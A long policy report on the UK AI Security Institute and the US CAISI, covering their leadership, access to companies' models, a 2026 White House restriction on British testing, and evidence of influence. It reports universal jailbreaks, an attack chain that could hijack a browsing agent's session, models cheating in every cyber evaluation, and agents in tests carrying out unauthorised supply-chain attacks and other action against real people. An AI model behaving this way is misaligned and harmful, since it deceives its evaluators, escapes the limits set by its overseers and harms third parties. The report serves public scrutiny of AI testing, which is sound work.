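The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Part of this money would pay for computers secure enough to stop foreign spies from stealing the company models stored on them. Congress would authorise the centre for five years. After three years, the Government Accountability Office would review its effectiveness and the National Academies would review the quality of its science.

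The plan would have helped with some of the problems of 2026. A director with a legal right to warn the President would have been harder to leave out of the decision on Mythos, and outside reviewers could have asked why the reports had stopped. But the memo proposes no fixed term for the director and no protection against dismissal, so it would not have saved Burns. It also focuses on warnings inside government and would not oblige the White House to let the centre publish. Even with the director's legal status, a President who distrusted the director could usually turn to another adviser.

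A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, recommends more distance from government. Commerce would sponsor a research centre run by an outside organisation, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The government would set the objectives and the laboratory would decide how to meet them. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could pay them more, and a new administration could not replace its director as easily as it can replace CAISI's. But it would need government money every year, and recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. It would work alongside CAISI, so someone in Commerce would still have to turn its findings into advice.

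Congress has been considering more modest steps. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing duties into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defence departments, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth.

### Does leadership explain the difference?

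Counting Burns and the acting director, each institute has had at least four people in charge in about three years, so turnover alone does not distinguish them. AISI's changes were more orderly, with Hogarth and Leung staying while the directors changed. CAISI also had some continuity, since its head of AI safety, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, remained through at least the first two changes of 2026. The clearest difference is that politicians intervened in CAISI's appointments, while nothing suggests that they forced out any of AISI's directors.

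The timing also shows that the vacant director's post did not cause these problems. Fall was still in charge when CAISI had little influence over the Mythos decision and when it was ordered to stop publishing. His experience of science agencies, the White House and an ARPA-model agency was about as close to the recommended background as a government is likely to get. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out three days after the department confirmed his resignation. A vacancy may still make it harder for CAISI to defend itself.

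CAISI's budget was already small before the troubles of 2026, and it limits how much the centre can test. But a lack of money can't be why publication stopped, because releasing a finished report costs very little.

Changes of government explain more, but their effects differed between the two countries. Labour inherited AISI from the Conservatives, renamed it and continued to support it. President Trump inherited an institute that President Biden had created, and his commerce secretary presented its new name as a break with the past. The British civil service may have softened the change, because the officials who ran AISI stayed when the ministers who had set it up left.

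The parent institution probably matters as well. AISI belongs to a department whose main responsibilities include AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. CAISI is part of a measurement laboratory in a department that promotes business, and it competes with much larger security agencies for the same work. Most leading AI companies are American, so decisions about their models affect American investors, exports and military suppliers. That gives cabinet members and business leaders strong reasons to make these decisions themselves, and it would have made CAISI's position difficult under any director.

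## How AI safety institutes gain and lose access to companies' models

Access to companies' models is the only design feature that an AI safety institute cannot get from its own government alone. Legislators can fund it and ministers can relax its hiring rules, but companies own the models. In 2026 the White House also began to influence who could see them. That September, AISI had no access to Anthropic's most powerful new model, although its budget and legal position had not changed.

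### What a tester gets to see

An institute with access only to the public product can use it as any customer can, without permission, but by the time it finds a problem, criminals have the product too. If a company shares an early version before release, the company has time to fix what the testers find, but it may keep training the model after they finish. Their results may therefore not describe the model that customers get.

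Testers often want a version of a model with its safeguards removed so that they can measure dangerous capabilities. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 per cent of a set of dangerous questions but refuses nine out of ten of them. Someone testing the ordinary version would get correct answers to only 8 per cent, while someone who later found a reliable jailbreak might get close to 80 per cent. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

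Some companies also let testers read a model's internal reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. This can show, for example, that the model has noticed it is being tested. An institute that had the model's weights could also run the model on its own computers, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and study the activity inside it. But the weights are a company's most valuable secret, and few government offices could protect them from a foreign intelligence service.

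Information about training helps testers interpret their results. A model's high score on a biology test means less if its training data included the questions, and only the company can say whether it did.

CAISI has had access to early versions of companies' models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers also "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings. AISI has tested early versions from several companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had also given AISI versions without some safeguards and had let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

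Neither institute appears to hold the weights of the leading companies' closed models, and companies don't tell AISI how they train their best ones.

### From promises to agreements

Rishi Sunak said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies and governments agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not specify which models the companies would share, at what stage or for how long.

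These gaps soon caused problems. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know how long Britain's tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. One of Anthropic's founders told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

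Access improved within months, without any new law. In April 2024, according to AISI, it and the American institute agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and AISI shared its results with the American institute. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies may have become more willing to give access because AISI now had a team that could run useful tests, though they also had reason to cooperate while both governments were considering regulation.

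In December 2025 AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which promised to share its proprietary models, data and ideas and to publish joint reports with AISI (Google DeepMind, 2025). The research topics in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* include monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy. This is a broader arrangement than giving AISI a model for a fortnight, and AISI's researchers may learn some of what they don't know about how companies build models.

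The agreement was part of a larger deal between Google DeepMind and AISI's parent department, DSIT. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers both security and the government's plan to make more use of AI. A wider deal gives the company more reasons to stay on good terms with Britain, but it also gives ministers more to lose if AISI publishes something that embarrasses the company. The memorandum describes the two sides' "shared intent", so AISI probably could not enforce it in court.

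On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

Microsoft also agreed to work with AISI. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in similar terms. Both accounts are about developing better tests, and agreeing to do that does not commit Microsoft to hand over each new model. Counting the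 companies with agreements would therefore overstate AISI's access to models.

### Washington's growing control over releases

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, but by the summer of 2026 American companies had strong reasons to please their government. Trump stated in his executive order of 2 June that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The government approved a wider launch in July.

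The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the government's scheme "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's statement supports the Center's account. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that the White House was choosing which companies could join the early-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously run themselves. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources described something closer to an order.

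In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. Two months later it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### The interruption of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in early September without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that only American organisations had vetted the model and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, also called it the first time. Politico's report from April 2024 suggests that it was only the first time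 since such testing had become routine.

Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The British government replied that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some people in Britain feared that only the US government would be able to review frontier models in future.

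On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was also among the officials reported to have halted CAISI's publications.

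It isn't clear when the White House first made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the request had prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. If so, the company knew about it at least three weeks before the public did. That is plausible, because Anthropic was already coordinating access with the government when it released the model. The administration official also described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model".

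It is less clear what OpenAI did. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official, because the White House wanted American agencies to go first, and they may already have finished with Astra. On 22 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered these models, but neither company confirmed whether it had kept them from AISI. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

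The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The security argument is reasonable for a model that can find flaws in software, since each flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it. But it is a weak reason to keep a close ally's testers out for more than a short time, particularly if they use the model on the company's own computers and never hold its weights. The argument about nationality would apply for as long as the companies are American.

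The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the US administration had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep testing models before release. Reuters reported that American developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

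*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned "after 17 days", which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. That figure probably understates how long AISI went without full access, because at least five weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

The White House has not publicly explained why the restriction ended. The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan credited cooperation with the US and King Charles's recent AI summit, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. As a minister, Narayan has an interest in describing the result as a diplomatic success. The administration was also becoming more open to safety rules. Two days before the reversal,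 its new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. The American agencies might also have finished their reviews.

### What the interruption reveals about access

The interruption was a kind of natural test because AISI's access changed quickly while its other features mostly stayed the same. Bloomberg described AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It also had a large technical staff, leaders who knew the companies well and several years of practice. These advantages did not prevent the interruption, so they are not enough to secure access, though AISI might never have gained access without them.

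Cooperation between the two institutes did not prevent it either. They had agreed in 2024 to share access to models and had published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The request came from the White House, which was not bound by the good working relations of a centre in the Commerce Department.

In this case, Anthropic had worked with AISI for over two years and gave no sign of wanting to stop, whereas most people discussing voluntary access had assumed the danger was a company refusing to cooperate. AISI needs the consent of an American company and the tolerance of the American government, and Britain has very little control over whether that government tolerates the arrangement. CAISI needs only its own government's support, and that government can put great pressure on the companies.

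One episode lasting a few weeks is too little evidence to judge how much safety suffered. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so few people in Britain could have misused it directly. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a model could endanger Britain without being sold there, and Britain has good reason to want to know what it can do.

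Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI can prepare for a possible loss of access by developing its tests on models it already has, so that it needs less time with a new one, but it still has to use the new model to find out what it can do.

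### What companies get in return

A company that gives an institute access gets free work from people it might struggle to hire, and help from people with classified knowledge. An AI company can employ good biologists, but it cannot easily find out whether a model's answer would help someone overcome a specific obstacle to making a weapon, because governments keep much of the relevant information secret. CAISI brings experts from across the US government into its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST says that the agreements lead to voluntary improvements in companies' products.

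Testing can also give a company credibility, because it can tell customers that a government has tested its model, even though AISI says that its tests are not endorsements. That credibility depends on the institute's reputation for independence, so the company has some reason to tolerate criticism.

American companies have further reasons to work with their government. The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that a classified benchmark determines which models the American scheme covers, so a company must take part to learn whether its model is included. The government also helps choose the partners who get models early, and companies may hope that cooperation will head off stricter regulation. AISI can offer none of these incentives. Fear of regulation also used to encourage companies to cooperate with it, but a company that no longer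 expects Britain to legislate has less reason to volunteer.

Some of the benefits to companies will probably shrink. As companies build larger safety teams and automate more of their testing, an outside team that repeats their work becomes less useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Classified knowledge should keep its value for longer, because companies cannot get it by hiring or automating. But the US government has plenty of its own classified knowledge, and may prefer that American companies rely on that.

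Companies could also have more to lose from cooperating in the future. A three-week test matters little to a company with a comfortable lead, but it could cost a company sales if a rival is about to launch a better model. Companies may therefore be least willing to wait for the most important tests.

### The European AI Office's legal powers

The European Union has given its testers legal powers that neither institute has. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is following the Act, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most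 capable models.

For such an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds serious problems, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

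Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has the legal power to demand deeper access than AISI or CAISI is known to have had. But the Act does not require companies to submit every model for government testing before release. The Commission evaluates models to check compliance or investigate a risk, and it must give reasons when it requests access. Before making a formal demand, it can discuss the model's safeguards with the company in a "structured dialogue". AISI's voluntary access usually comes earlier and involves less paperwork, which can be more useful to a tester than a stronger right to see a model after its launch.

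The Act would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Its rules for these models apply when a company places a model on the European market, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations.

### British proposals

AISI has no power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would require legislation. In February 2024, before Labour won power, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangements with a statutory code and make companies share their test results. Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, AISI still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

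The proposals of autumn 2026 would not have given AISI a right to test unreleased models. Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, report more security breaches involving AI. The government would learn more about attacks after they happen, but the duty to report would fall on the victims, not on the companies that build the models.

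In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much more ambitious bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Jones, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to track and limit earlier systems that might lead to it. Tracking them might well require access to models, but most frontier development takes place in the United States, where a British ban would not apply. Bills from individual MPs also rarely become law without the government's support.

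Ministers have focused more on diplomacy. Narayan planned to argue in October that the leading companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek international safety standards. An international agreement could commit the American government to giving other countries' testers access to companies' models, which a British law could not do. But Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

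### Should access be compulsory?

*Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues that the US government should vet frontier models before release and block any that fail. It says that under a voluntary scheme, companies "can walk away at any time". The companies most likely to refuse are careless ones and those with something to hide, which are also the ones that most need vetting.

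Competition strengthens the argument for requiring tests by law. If two companies are about to launch similar models and a proper test takes three weeks, a company that waits alone may lose customers to the other. Both therefore have a reason to skip the test, even if both think it is worthwhile. A law that made both wait would remove the disadvantage of testing, at least among the companies it covered.

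Legal powers can also protect companies from arbitrary treatment. The Center for American Progress objects to the administration's control over releases largely because it is secret and has no basis in legislation. It wants Congress to let the government temporarily restrict a model, but with published requirements and a right to go to court. Companies that oppose compulsory testing might prefer such testing to an unpublished framework backed by the threat of export controls.

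The main argument against compulsion is that companies would become less candid. A law can specify an early version of a model, a testing period and a list of documents, but it is much harder to require an engineer to call a tester about a result that looks wrong, or to mention a company concern that nobody has asked about. If a company's answers could lead to a fine or a blocked launch, its lawyers would want to check them first, and AISI could end up with less useful information even though its access was guaranteed.

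Legal powers do not guarantee openness. Employees of Emergent BioSolutions reportedly hid warning labels from FDA inspectors. But the FDA could still keep doses from the company's factory off the market, which a body that tests only by voluntary agreement could not have done.

Even if companies are more candid when they cooperate voluntarily, a law could guarantee a minimum, such as several weeks' access to an early version of a model and to a version without safeguards, and leave deeper research to voluntary agreements like the one with Google DeepMind. The law could punish a company for refusing access but not for what the testers found. That would reduce the incentive to hide problems but not remove it, because an institute that discovered a serious danger would have to warn ministers, who might act against the company.

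The European rules may eventually provide evidence on whether compulsion makes companies less open. Four months is too short to judge, and comparing the rules' effects with Britain's experience will be difficult because openness is hard to measure. It would help to know whether companies that face a legal demand from the AI Office still give AISI the same model versions and explanations as before.

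For Britain, enforcement may be a bigger problem than candour. Companies can delay launching products in places where they dislike the rules, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU, a much larger market than Britain. A British duty tied to sales in Britain would have the same gap as the European law and would not have covered Mythos 5.1. A broader duty could require an American company to share a model when the US government was asking it not to, and the company would almost certainly obey the US government.

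Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should make itself less dependent on early access. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. AISI could also help set standards for a British industry of private AI testers, and research ways to verify what AI systems have done and to trace the actions of AI agents. This work would continue whatever the White House decided. But AISI's staff learn what to test for partly by using the newest models, and early access is one of the main reasons experts give up higher salaries to join. Without it, AISI might gradually lose the expertise this work needs.

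## Evidence that AI safety institutes changed decisions

By the interruption in September 2026, AISI and CAISI had each been testing unreleased models for about two years. There are records of companies repairing models or governments changing policies because of this work, but the institutes, the companies and ministers wrote most of them.

### Counting models and flaws

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to Beaumont. DSIT repeated the figure in its report on the year to March 2026. The total must be higher now, because AISI has since published tests of newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

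The government made its most direct claim of influence in March 2026, when Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Beaumont had earlier described "dozens" of vulnerabilities in the two companies' safeguards against biological misuse, including universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question.

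Neither statement reports how many flaws companies left unfixed or how serious each one was. Fixing 40 flaws would be impressive if there were 45 in total, but worrying if there were 400.

Large totals can also mislead. Beaumont said a joint exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The figure more likely counts successful attacks than separate faults, and many of those attacks could have exploited the same weakness.

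### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

More detailed evidence dates from September 2025, when AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work together.

According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser on someone's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the system, but they found the flaws in the version already on sale. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of misleading the agent could have taken over a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

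The repair matched the finding and followed it almost immediately, which is good evidence that the finding prompted it. OpenAI might have found the flaws itself eventually, but it is very unlikely that it would have done so that same day.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI said it responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its rules, and further training the automated classifiers that look for dangerous conversations.

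Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic said it had redesigned the safeguards against that whole class of attack.

In all these cases the company had its own good reasons to make the repair. A jailbreak is embarrassing, and fixing one usually costs much less than postponing a launch. None of the accounts describes a company delaying a release or abandoning a capability because an institute asked it to. Such a request would be a harder test of influence, since the company would have to give up something it wanted.

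Publishing a worrying result also does not guarantee a response. On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Outsiders cannot tell from this finding whether OpenAI changed the model.

### An accident during testing

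One of the clearest changes was to AISI's own testing systems. During a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made. Later that month, it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack.

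AISI was responsible for both the finding and the decision, so the link between them is easy to trace. Disclosing such an embarrassing failure also makes its other reports a little more credible. But an institute that asks companies to contain their models must be able to contain them too, and the accident gives companies a reason to be careful about what they lend AISI, especially models without safeguards.

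### Inspect

AISI has probably had its widest influence on other testers, through Inspect, the free testing software it released in 2024. A tester supplies the questions or tasks, decides which tools the model may use, and chooses how to mark the answers, sometimes by having another model mark them. Inspect then runs the test and records what the model did. Teams that write their own software can get different results from the same model because they set up the test slightly differently. Shared software removes some of these differences in setup.

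Some of the other institutes and evaluators that use Inspect are in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Beaumont says companies use AISI's tools too. AISI has since released other software, including tools that isolate agents during a test and tools that help people read the long records agents produce.

The spread of Inspect is in one respect better evidence than the totals of flaws, because its adopters were free to use something else and most had little reason to flatter AISI. Outsiders can also inspect the code. But adopting it is only a decision about how to measure a model. A company could run all its tests in Inspect and still release what it would have released anyway.

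### Published measurements

On 18 December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which combined the results of two years of testing. It covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A public account of trends can help ministers, other governments and businesses that will never see the private test results used by the companies that made the models.

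One of AISI's measurements later reached the Prime Minister. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026. If a model can complete a one-hour task today, an eight-month doubling time implies tasks of about 2.8 hours (2^(12/8)) in a year, while a five-month doubling time implies about 5.3 hours (2^(12/5)).

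The direction of the trend is much more certain than the exact doubling time. The tests behind the trend cover a narrow set of tasks, and in July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI also found that letting an agent use more computing power changes both the agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

Before officials told it to pause publication in June 2026, CAISI had published tests of American models and several Chinese ones. Its reports on Chinese models could inform businesses and legislators even if the developers ignored them. At least one legislator used the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared despite the pause. Khanna quoted its finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what the department would do about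 it. This was a useful effect, though it falls short of a changed decision.

Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Removing them would make it harder to trace any influence the centre had.

### Britain's security measures of October 2026

AISI's founders expected it to influence governments as well as companies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the institute's research would inform British and international policy, and that it should keep the country from being "caught off guard". By that standard, AISI succeeds if it keeps ministers well informed, even if no company delays a launch.

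The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures the government announced on 12 October 2026. The government would make more use of advanced AI in its own cyber defences, after two pilots helped officials find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. It would also consider new rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how Britain should respond to a major incident involving AI agents.

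AISI clearly had a part in this, since it was one of the bodies that issued the announcement and had recently dealt with an agent incident of its own. Ministers may well have planned for a larger incident because of that experience, though the announcement does not mention it. AISI's job under the new policy also does not show that it caused the policy.

Ministers had other reasons to act. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" in recent weeks from AI companies and their employees, and expected the government to take them seriously. Many of the measures were promises to examine a problem, so even if AISI deserved all the credit for them, the policy changes so far would be modest.

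### The letter to the Prime Minister

The most prominent example of AISI's possible influence is a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated 29 November. The next day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

The letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months" because AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control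 it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read the main conclusion aloud to the committee. This is stronger evidence of influence than the dates alone, because he gave AISI's judgement as a reason for his own. Some press accounts went further. Woollacott wrote that Burnham's comments "were based on" AISI's research. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) introduced his plans with the words "Having received a letter".

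The order of events suggests that the letter played a smaller role, since it came too late to have caused two of Burnham's commitments. He set out the core of the policy at the United Nations on 22 September, over two months before the letter. He promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). By 12 October, Narayan was saying that Burnham had also made AI a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

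Other events in the days before the speech pushed Burnham towards a public statement. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline the previous week, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, he had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis.

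Some of the announcements on 30 November were new or more specific, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham would chair a cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The letter may have influenced these plans, but a cabinet committee and an international agreement usually take more than a day to prepare. AISI's earlier conversations with Burnham are a more likely influence.

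The letter probably gave Burnham evidence and wording for a policy he already favoured, and perhaps made his warning more urgent. AISI may have had more influence on the original policy, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Burnham's AI adviser until the end of September. But her advice to him was private, so nobody outside government can tell.

The letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. A Prime Minister is more likely to ask for advice to be published if it supports his plans than if it embarrasses him, so the published advice may make AISI look more influential than it is. Burnham also asked the companies to be open and to work with AISI on new standards, but he did not require them to do anything.

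### The case against the institutes

Critics can accept all these examples and still object that an institute can only advise. In October 2026 Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but the companies would still decide whether their control was adequate. A year earlier, a member of the House of Lords had asked whether the government would give AISI binding powers. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. AISI said in October 2026 that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

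Compulsory testing might not solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, companies' legal duty to be tested would therefore have little practical effect.

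Another complaint is that outsiders cannot verify most of AISI's successes. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee seeking evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce also complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. This may have been just poor administration, but an institute that does so much confidential work needs to be especially open with the people who can scrutinise it.

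The third objection concerns the risks that AISI studies. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said its new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the change in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It saw AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, and argued that security weaknesses in frontier models could make such uses dangerous. A tester that helps a government adopt a technology may find it harder to advise that government against using it.

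AISI's published work since the change is broader than its name suggests. It has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how much AI raises productivity at work, and whether models tell people they are AI when asked. It also ran a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants. Critics could reasonably reply that publishing research is different from pressing companies to change their products, and AISI's best-documented fixes all concern security or misuse.

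### The defenders' replies

Ministers argue that finding and fixing flaws early is valuable in itself. AISI can do this without the power to block a launch, and the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic support the argument. Some secrecy is also unavoidable, because publishing every weakness in a model could help attackers and would make the company less likely to share its next one.

Narayan defended the government's emphasis on expertise with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate of just four people. The example is a good argument for hiring people who understand a dangerous technology, but a weaker defence of AISI's present position, because the inspectors had laws to enforce.

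Outside observers were still divided over AISI in autumn 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with developments in America and China, but thought it was following "a delicate path". In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri called it "highly effective", citing the flaws it had found, the spread of its tools, its recruitment of experts, and the similar bodies other countries had set up.

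Cavanaugh and Camilleri's praise of AISI is less independent than it looks. They cite the annual report of DSIT, AISI's parent department, for the dozens of flaws. Their source for AISI's success in recruitment is the Civil Service Commission, which designed the hiring pilot with AISI. The claims may be true, but repeating them in an outside assessment adds no evidence for them.

### Why influence is hard to measure

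AISI benefits from reporting that companies fixed the flaws it found, because this helps to justify its budget. The companies benefit too, because they appear responsible and responsive. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would be. Neither has much reason to publicise a warning that the company ignored.

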